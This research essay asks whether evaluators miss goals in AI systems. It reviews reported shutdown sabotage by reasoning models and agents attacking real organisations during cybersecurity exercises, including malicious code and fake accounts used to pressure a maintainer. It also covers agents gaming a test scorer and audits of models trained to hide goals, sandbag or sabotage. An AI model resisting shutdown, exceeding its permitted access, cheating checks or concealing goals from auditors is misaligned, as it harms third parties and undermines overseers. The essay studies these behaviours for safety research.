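In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, had models solve a series of math problems on a computer. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. Some sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and continued with the problems. Small Wars Journal (2025) reported that o3, a model from OpenAI, did this in 79 of 100 runs.

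A model could resist shutdown because it values its own survival, because it wants to finish the problems it was given, or because it is unsure which of two conflicting instructions to follow. Palisade tried to rule out confusion by making the instructions clearer. According to its report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, one version asked the model to "please allow yourself to be shut down," while the strongest said that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction." Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted.

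Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reaches a more reassuring conclusion. The researchers work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so they know more than most people about how models work. They ran a modified version of Palisade's test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each set of instructions. The model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown partway through would make it fail the whole task.

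| What Gemini 2.5 Pro learned | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until it was imminent | 7% |
| In advance, that a shutdown might come and that it must comply | 84% |
| In advance, that allowing shutdown took precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that the model itself would be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, with the shutdown coming only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

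The 7 percent can't be compared directly with Palisade's figures because Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Google DeepMind counted the model as failing to comply if it did anything other than immediately ask for the next problem, such as saving work or submitting answers early. Even with the advance warning, the model sometimes tried to disable the shutdown script.

The clearest instructions gave shutdown priority and also told the model to keep asking for problems. The second instruction was added because the model had sometimes done nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84 to 100 percent may therefore have come from explaining how to comply. The same instructions ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, over 500 runs.

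The last row of the table is the best evidence against a drive to survive. A model that wanted to stay on would have as much reason to resist after the test as during it, but Gemini complied every time once it had nothing left to finish. In the runs with an advance warning, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning about completing the task or saving its progress.

The model could still have a weaker preference for survival, as Google DeepMind accepts. The researchers threatened to wipe the model only when they used instructions that already produced full compliance. A mild preference would have been more likely to show if they had added the threat to the weaker warning, which produced 84 percent compliance. It is also unclear whether the model treated the threat as real. In 89 percent of the runs where it failed to comply despite the warning, it raised the possibility that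 the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

Palisade's own prompts worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even in Google DeepMind's version of the test. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models and confirms that several sometimes subvert a shutdown to finish a task. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A wish to survive doesn't explain why the instruction's location matters. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

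### A disagreement about which goal

In the comments under Google DeepMind's post, one critic thought the researchers had missed what was worrying about the behavior. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so even a model whose only goal is to finish a math test has a reason to stay on. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. In the critic's view, clear instructions worked because current models prioritize following instructions over staying on, and future models may not.

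A member of the team replied that a model may resist shutdown because it would stop the particular task the model is doing, or because training may have given the model a general tendency to preserve itself. The results fit the first explanation and don't rule out the second. The critic answered that the distinction matters little, since a model would only have to notice that staying on helps with many tasks.

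The critic is right that the goal of finishing a task can be enough to make a model resist shutdown. But a model that resists only to finish its task should allow shutdown afterward, as the three models in Google DeepMind's test did. Evaluators who need to predict when a model will resist therefore need to know whether it resists only for that reason.

Both sides agreed that the model was trying to finish the math problems. "Instruction ambiguity" describes a model trying to work out what its user wants most, though the phrase may sound mechanical. Nobody in the exchange argued that the model couldn't want to finish a test because it is made of matrix multiplication.

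### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI reported that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The article also describes a proposal by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones.

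For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

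The order of events supports this. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scorer accept their cheats. Agents that already had a universal cheat had little need for stolen solutions, but they still needed to know what the scorer would accept.

The other explanations fit less well. The agents may have mistaken Hugging Face for part of a simulated exercise, which would explain why they treated it as a permitted target but not why they spent days on the scorer. Obedience also fits poorly if their task was to solve the exercises, because cheating earns credit without solving anything. The agents seem more like the coin-collecting agent, which had learned an unintended goal.

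The evidence for this motive is also imperfect, because the investigators relied on transcripts of what the agents did and wrote, and noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

### Anthropic's second explanation

Anthropic first treated its own incidents as closer to accidents. On July 30, 2026, the company disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation, Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake.

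In September, Anthropic revised this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also covers a fourth incident. The company now thought its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

Its researchers had meanwhile tested the rival explanations. They took a transcript up to a certain point, changed some of the information in it, and let the model continue from there many times to see what it would do next.

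| Model | What the researchers changed | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added evidence that the internet was real | Continued in about 45% of runs, much as before |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that it was reaching a live public system | Never continued by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | Engaged with the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
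| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Engaged with the target in 23% of runs, almost always only to read |
| Internal research model | Allowed it to end an impossible task without penalty | Gave up in every run, within four turns of losing its assigned target |

These results suggest a different explanation for each model. Simply mistaking the target for a simulation doesn't explain Mythos 5's behavior well, because the added evidence changed what it wrote but not what it did. It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but continued just as often. It could also recognize such evidence. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece on its own, judged that 79 percent came from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly said so in only 1 percent of cases.

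But Mythos 5 abandoned its original route when the transcript left no doubt. A model that wanted to harm real companies would have had no reason to stop there. The results fit a model that was trying to finish its exercise and continued whenever it was in doubt.

When asked, Opus 4.7 usually said that it had permission and that the company was real, not simulated, so its behavior changed with evidence about permission but not with evidence about reality. The internal research model's readiness to quit is hard to reconcile with a desire to break into things. An early version of Opus 4.6, the model in the fourth incident, tried eight times to abandon its exercise, but a fault in the setup prevented it. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task.

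Studying the numbers inside Mythos 5 made the researchers more inclined to suspect that it had hidden doubts about whether its environment was simulated. They used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the tool's description of the internal activity indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions.

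The July explanation resembles step 5 in one respect, because it gave the models too little responsibility for what they did. But the company made this error by accepting the models' own account of what they believed, not by denying them a mind. One of its automated monitors, an AI system that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage, would have made the same error. When the researchers tested it on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. A little machine framing might have helped here. Viewers of the machine video were somewhat less likely to accept Theta's self-contradictory answers.

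### Replaying an attack with the facts changed

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also had an incident with Mythos 5 that July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. During the attack, the model called the people it was targeting "personas."

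Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a mistaken belief was to blame for the attack by replaying it with simulated tools in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When a transcript becomes too long, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer.

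With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Even with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Neither a mistaken belief nor obedience explains those three runs well, although developers would normally put such a prohibition in the instructions rather than in a summary.

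Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

The replays seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an outright statement stopped Mythos 5, possibly because the information appeared at a different point. Anthropic also tested a reminder of which systems the exercise covered. The reminder stopped the model in 90 percent of runs when it was the last thing in the model's context, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. The UK researchers put their edits in a summary and then let the model work for up to 50 turns, so the edits may have lost influence in the same way.

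Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning," probably to complete its task. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them, so lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause.

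This may attribute slightly too much to the model. A system that tends to continue whatever it has been doing would also keep producing arguments for continuing, whether or not it favored that conclusion. The fading effect of reminders fits this simpler explanation. So does a result from Anthropic's internal research model, which backed off in every run when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and in 5.5 percent of runs otherwise. Researchers could test the two explanations by starting Mythos 5 on a transcript in which it had already concluded that the maintainer was real. If it kept to that conclusion just as persistently, the bias would be toward consistency rather than finishing the task.

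Even so, momentum alone doesn't explain everything Mythos 5 did. In both incidents it tried new approaches when earlier ones failed, which is typical of goal-directed behavior. These studies also meet some of the standards Summerfield and colleagues set for research on scheming, because they include control conditions and report how often the behavior occurred.

### Goals that cause no incident

In all of these cases, people who knew how language models work credited them with goals, and often with beliefs and excuses too. So knowing the mechanism doesn't prevent evaluators from seeing goals. It could still make them slower to do so. None of the investigations tested this by comparing evaluators who were thinking about mechanism with others who weren't.

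The investigators also had a reason to look for a motive, because they knew that something had gone wrong. The offer of $10 gave people judging the parking robot a similar reason. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. An evaluator who reads an ordinary transcript has no such reason to look for a motive.

Incidents are a poor guide to how often evaluators miss goals. Suppose ten models each have a goal that nobody intended. Two of them do something conspicuous, and investigators correctly identify the goal in both cases. The published record will contain two successes and no failures, although evaluators missed the other eight goals.

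Even conspicuous behavior can go unnoticed for months. The fourth incident in Anthropic's assessment took place in January 2026, but the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. But the first stage of that search looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that quietly steered its users toward its developer's products.

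A larger experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues shows that a visible outcome can hide what a model was trying to do. They gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how far each went towards attacking outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, in none. But when GPT-5.5 stopped short, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, not harm or the limits of the exercise. Counting only attempted deliveries would group it with Opus 5.5, which also made none but usually gave harm or the limits of the exercise as its reason.

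Opus 5.5's record is also hard to interpret, because newer Anthropic models more often suspected that they were being tested for alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same clean results as one with no harmful aims. Evaluators can't count the goals they missed in such cases unless they know the model's goals independently, as they do when researchers have deliberately trained a goal into it.

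## Models trained to have a known hidden goal

Researchers can establish which goal a system has by training it in a setting where two goals lead to the same behavior, then changing the setting so that they lead to different behavior. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this with the coin-collecting agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so an agent seeking the coin would have played the same way as one simply heading right. When the coin was placed at random, the agent still went to the end of the level. It might have been heading for the wall, but further tests suggested that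 it had learned to move right.

Counting coins alone could have hidden whether an agent was pursuing the coin, since an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. In a retest described in *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. Without the baseline, the trained agent would seem to be pursuing the coin with mixed success. Langosco and colleagues calculated their own baseline by making the coin invisible.

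Small changes in training also changed the goal. The agent became much better at seeking the coin when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to change the goal.

### A game with a hidden motive

Researchers can also plant a goal in a language model and ask other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) organized a well-known contest of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Contestants examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had dozens of odd behaviors, all driven by one hidden goal. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* lists some of these behaviors, including putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. The hidden goal was to get high scores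 from the reward model, a program that rates a model's answers during training.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) credit Marks and colleagues in *AuditBench* with the idea of training a model on documents about a behavior instead of examples of it. They also report that three of the four teams detected the model's objective even though it had been trained to conceal it. Some of the successful work used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams identified the objective by looking at which features were active.

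To win, an auditor had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviors. Someone could accurately report that the model overuses chocolate and has a bad coding style, and still miss what the two have in common. The record of separate acts at Yerkes had the same weakness. But in this game, studying the model's mechanism helped people find the goal, which is the opposite of what the argument about machine framing predicts.

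People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore built automated auditors from language models. The agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* solved the same game in 13 percent of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. The same project found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to solving the game.

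*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents found the root of the model's behavior more effectively with a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words than with other tools, and that they could do so without the training data. The tool's false descriptions usually get the general theme right. For example, it may name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Anthropic used a tool of this kind on Mythos 5.

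### Fifty-six models to audit

Testing auditors on one model can't show how often they miss hidden behaviors in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that displayed the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the behavior had appeared. Because the models often disclosed their behavior when asked, the researchers used one of two methods to train them not to. The more effective method also penalized examples of disclosure.

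The researchers used an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. It investigated each model and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
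| Replies from a version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering made the results worse because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads. The results also depended heavily on how the model was trained. Across all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest kind of model, which was trained on documents, and in 22.2 percent on the hardest, which was trained on conversations and given the stricter training against confession.

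Many of the auditor's misses happened because it didn't think of the right hypothesis. One model wrote code that only passed the specific tests it was given. The auditor's tools pointed to the format of programming contests, but it kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on, and the auditor mistook this for sycophancy. The auditor could have made both errors without doubting that a machine can have a goal. It already knew that each model had something to find, so these runs can't show whether it would have suspected anything without being told.

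A hidden behavior is not necessarily a goal. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one of their models as secretly wanting users to become attached to it and steering conversations toward that end. This is a goal if the model changes its approach when a user resists. Growing peppier may just be a habit. The success rates are therefore only a rough guide to how often auditors would miss goals.

### Adding innocent models

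All 56 models had a hidden goal, so the benchmark can measure misses but not false alarms. Two other games included models with no hidden goal.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and another, the auditors, tried to identify which were sandbagging, or concealing their abilities. Two performed poorly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the first team could give them distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three benign models. After getting permission to train the models, they still classified only two of the five correctly.

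These auditors knew how language models work and were too quick to suspect concealment, which is some evidence against a general tendency to attribute too little to AI systems. But five models are too few to estimate error rates, and the other team had designed the decoys to look suspicious. A password that switches off poor performance is also much simpler than a goal.

Auditors did better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work and mixed them with two benign ones. One researcher used about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditor and correctly classified all five models within two hours. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a "hidden goal" of sabotage.

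On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single transcripts almost always noted the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries into one report. The benign models had also misbehaved in various ways, so their averages looked much like the saboteurs'. An institute could miss a goal like this even if every reader of the transcripts recognized it.

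Sometimes tests produce no evidence of a hidden goal for an evaluator to recognize. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their answers. One, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a matching control model without the hidden behavior. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the behavior, with 100 replies from each model, and it appeared at indistinguishable rates in the two groups. An evaluator who had only those replies could not be blamed for missing the hidden behavior.

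Kane and colleagues could tell the two models in each pair apart by training both further on blatant examples of the behavior, while letting only a small share of each model's parameters change. Models that already had the behavior learned to show it openly sooner than the controls.

### What auditors know before they start

Nobody appears to have compared auditors who think of a model as a mechanism with auditors who think of it as an agent. The closest study is *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), which changed the background material given to automated auditors. The auditors invented coding tasks and tried to provoke certain kinds of misbehavior, including reward hacking (here, using unintended workarounds on impossible tasks). Other models scored the results from 1 to 10.

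Giving the auditor records of the target's behavior on a related test raised scores for reward hacking in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of the research behind the test was enough to produce most of this increase. Giving the auditor a real codebase to draw on lowered the scores in two pairings, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3. These materials had no consistent effect on scores for the other two kinds of misbehavior.

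A paragraph of background can therefore change what an audit finds. But Slater and colleagues measured how much misbehavior the auditors provoked, not how they interpreted it. To isolate the effect of machine framing on judgment, the proposed experiment has to give every evaluator the same evidence.

An auditor's basic instructions can change how much evidence it needs before reporting a hidden goal. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) told an automated auditor that a model "may have had" one hidden behavior inserted, and that models without one would still invent a "goal" under the instructions they had received, but usually a generic one that changed from answer to answer. The auditor also had to name the most likely hidden behavior even if the evidence was weak. That requirement probably makes the auditor less likely to miss a hidden behavior, but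 also less likely to correctly report that there is none, whatever it thinks a language model is.

### Measuring goal-directedness

An auditor's verdict is easier to check if researchers can measure how strongly the evidence supports a particular goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure based on Dennett's view that attributing a goal is justified when it helps predict behavior. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Researchers propose a goal, work out how a system pursuing it would probably act, and check how much better this predicts the system's real actions than random guessing does. For a single decision, the formula is:

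MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln p(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action the system took and n is the number of actions available. The probability p(a | s) comes from an imagined system that pursues the proposed goal:

p(a | s) = exp(β × u(a, s)) / sum of exp(β × u(a′, s)) over all available actions a′

The term u is how well an action serves the goal, and β is how reliably the imagined system picks good actions. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always chooses the best action. The formula uses whichever β best predicts the real system's actions, so a system can get a positive score even if it often makes mistakes.

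Suppose a hospital cart reaches a junction with the laundry on either the left or the right, and it takes the better corridor 90 percent of the time. The imagined system that best predicts the cart also takes the better corridor 90 percent of the time. The average of ln p is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Random guessing gives ln(1/2), or about −0.693. The cart's MEG is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A cart that always took the better corridor would score about 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

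A cart that always turns left, wherever the laundry is, can get the same scores:

| How often the laundry is on the left | Cart that takes the better corridor 90% of the time | Cart that always turns left |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 90% of mornings | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Half of mornings | 0.37 | 0 |

If the laundry never moves, the fixed script looks more goal-directed than the cart that seeks the laundry. The difference shows up only when the situation varies, as it did when researchers moved the coin in CoinRun. If the laundry were always on the right, the script would score 0.69 again, because MEG scores consistently avoiding an outcome no lower than reaching it.

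MEG also depends on which goals researchers think to test. A system may get a low score if nobody tested for the goal it pursues, so MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence, not as proof that the system has no goal. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions, so measuring how far a language model aims to produce its own text would tell us little. The researchers tested MEG only in a small grid world, and calculating it for a large model in a realistic setting may be impractical.

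Later work has measured language models more directly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* asks how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler. A model would score 0.75 if its towers averaged 17 cm, when random choices would average 14 cm and full use of its abilities would average 18 cm. The researchers estimated a model's abilities by testing it on each part of the task separately. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Encouraging them helped only somewhat. An auditor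 can't tell from a low score whether a model was making too little effort or pursuing something else.

A model's internal activity may help identify its goal when two goals predict the same moves. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that read information from that activity, on their grid-walking model. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and its goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Behavior alone was again ambiguous in a grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs, more often than one would expect if it were indifferent to the key.

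### Are planted goals easier to find?

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose problems arose unintentionally. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports, for 33 models, that brief training on a narrow topic can leave obvious marks. Szablewski and colleagues explain that exaggerating the average difference in internal activity between a trained model and the original often revealed what the training was about.

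To see how much the training method matters, Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to give small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools for examining the models' internals still varied greatly in how well they found the quirks. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how unplanned behaviors arise. They were much harder to find in models that had learned the quirk from another model's answers.

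But more natural models are not always harder to interpret. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reexamined 19 models from the same project. They found that a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into likely words worked better on models that had kept more of their general abilities. Clumsy training can damage a model so badly that it no longer explains itself. Taylor and colleagues add that sandbagging planted by training may be harder to detect than sandbagging a model arrives at by reasoning, because that reasoning would be visible.

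As a check, researchers can use hidden behaviors that arise without anyone planting them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. An earlier search found prompts that triggered these false claims, but none that made the model recommend hard drugs or lash out at users. When Kane and colleagues trained 5 percent of the adjustable parameters on examples of each behavior, the model reached 64 percent of its fully trained level for false claims about code and zero for the other two. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is less clear whether interpretability tools carry over in the same way.

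The objection is serious if the aim is to estimate how many real goals evaluators miss. It matters less when comparing two groups of evaluators who judge the same models, provided that the models are neither so easy that everyone succeeds nor so hard that everyone fails. But planted goals could still bias the comparison. If machine framing leads evaluators to study a model's internals, and planted goals are unusually easy to detect there, the framing will look more helpful than it would be with unplanned goals. Giving both groups only transcripts would avoid this bias.

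### Did the model learn the intended goal?

Training can also give a model a different goal from the one intended, as it did in CoinRun. An auditor who correctly described that goal would then get no credit.

Wang and colleagues recommend comparing cases that differ in a single feature to check whether a model has learned the intended bias. They trained medical models to have demographic biases, such as choosing more aggressive treatment for young patients. If such a model chooses aggressive treatment in 80 percent of cases that mention a young patient, and in 75 percent of the same cases without that detail, it has mostly learned to treat everyone aggressively. If the second figure were 10 percent, the intended bias would describe the model much better.

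Researchers can require a model to pass this kind of check before they include it in a study. In the sandbagging game, a model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on some test by at least 10 percentage points, and the improvement had to be statistically significant and repeatable. The password could not hint at how to solve the test. Meeting these conditions shows that the model already had the ability, but not that it was hiding it for a reason.

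Testing for a goal also requires changing the obstacles. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that their models displayed the planted behaviors more than the original model did, using 50 scenarios for each. That is good evidence that the training had an effect, but it doesn't show whether the models learned a goal or a habit.

Anthropic trained models to sabotage its own work and behave normally elsewhere, but they also sabotaged some unrelated coding tasks. Researchers should therefore score auditors against how a model behaves when tested, rather than what its training was meant to achieve.

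The supposedly benign models need the same scrutiny. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove quirks that the original model already had, so their auditor could report a real problem and be marked wrong. In Anthropic's game, one of the two benign models wrote a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. The auditor found no other clear sabotage and correctly judged the model benign, but a more suspicious auditor could reasonably have judged it a saboteur.

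## An experiment to separate missed goals from justified caution

To test whether machine framing makes evaluators miss goals, researchers would have to assign the framing at random, know which systems have the goal, and include systems that lack it. Earlier studies have met some of these conditions but not all.

People can often recognize a known goal from behavior alone. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) reports that 200 people who watched short animations identified the agents' goals correctly 78 percent of the time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 100 people a harder task in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four programs to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a moment of play with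 some explanation of the program's decision and chose one of the four goals. Because every program had a goal, the task could not show whether people see goals where there are none. A task described in *Intact animacy perception during chase detection in ASD* can, because participants watch four moving dots and say whether one is chasing another, and on some trials none is.

The closest precedent is an experiment in *I see moving people* (Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol, 2026). The researchers showed 74 people clouds of moving dots and asked whether each cloud contained a walking person. Half of the clouds did, but the researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that 75 percent did and told the others that 25 percent did. Those who expected more walkers said "yes" more readily. An experiment on machine framing could use the same design, with descriptions of AI systems in place of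 the false percentages.

### Systems with a goal and systems with a habit

Suppose researchers train a travel assistant to get users onto flights with an invented airline, Halden Air. If a user objects to the price, the assistant talks about legroom, and if the flight is full, it suggests another day. A matched control recommends Halden Air first just as often, but only out of habit. When the user objects or the flight is full, it moves on to the cheapest alternative. The first assistant is like the hospital cart that finds its way to the laundry, and the control is like the cart that follows a fixed route.

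The controls need training too, or evaluators could succeed by noticing odd phrasing that any extra training might cause. Kane and colleagues did this well, pairing a model that sometimes failed to warn users about dangers with a control trained to warn them every time. The AuditBench models are public and could supply some of the systems, but Sheshadri and colleagues compared them with an original model without such training. Anyone using them here would have to build controls and check that each behavior adapts to obstacles.

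The experiment could reasonably start with twenty pairs of systems. One system in each pair would have a goal, and the goal would differ from pair to pair. Every evaluator would judge one system from each pair, ten with the goal and ten without, and everyone judging a given system would read the same few conversations. Some of the goals should be strange, because people may miss a goal that makes little sense to them, whatever they think about machines. When Towers and colleagues described only a program's next move, participants chose "survive" or "eat dots" in 255 of 400 answers, although these were the right answers only half the time.

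### Three descriptions with the same information

Before seeing any conversations, each evaluator would read a description of how the systems work. A computer would assign one of three versions at random. They might include sentences like these:

| Version | Sample sentences |
|---|---|
| Machine | The program calculates a probability for each possible next word and outputs a likely one. Training adjusted it until its output scored higher. |
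| Neutral | The system produces a likely next word, based on a probability for each possible word. After training, its replies scored higher. |
| Agent | The assistant weighs how likely each possible next word is and picks a likely one. In training, it learned to write replies that scored higher. |

The versions contain the same facts and differ mostly in their verbs. A one-sentence reminder above each conversation would keep the framing in evaluators' minds. The neutral group needs a description of the same length, because reading or watching anything can have an effect. In the video study by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched a video were more confident in their ratings of language models than people who had watched none (4.95 versus 4.47 out of 7). Viewers of the machine video also felt more positive about the models than those who had watched none, so researchers should ask evaluators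 how much they like the systems.

Careful wording can't guarantee that the versions carry equal information, since "weighs" may suggest thought and "calculates" may suggest none. The design is a better safeguard because every evaluator reads one description that applies to all twenty systems and so gives no clue about which of them have the goal. In the earlier hospital cart example, a wiring diagram could properly change someone's mind because it belonged to a particular cart. If an evaluator here becomes worse at telling the systems apart, evidence in the description can't be the reason.

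A description could still suggest that goals are rare, which would be a sensible reason to demand more evidence. The researchers should therefore tell all participants, truthfully, that half of the systems have the goal. A second version could leave out this information, because real evaluators don't know how common hidden goals are.

### Verdicts, confidence and predictions

For each system, evaluators would first answer yes or no to a question such as "Does this system work toward getting users to fly with Halden Air?" All three groups would see the same wording and the same definition of a goal, under which a system can have one without feelings or awareness. Naming the goal makes the answers easy to score, because an evaluator who notices some other quirk in a control system doesn't have to count it as a goal. It also makes the task easier than a real audit, where nobody knows what to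 look for, so the experiment would not detect failures to think of the right goal, like those of the automated auditor on AuditBench.

Evaluators would then say how confident they are. Their confidence is useful for checking the statistics but is a poor measure of whether their answers are correct. Towers and colleagues told some participants only about the program's next move. Those in this group who were "very confident" chose the right goal 20.8 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

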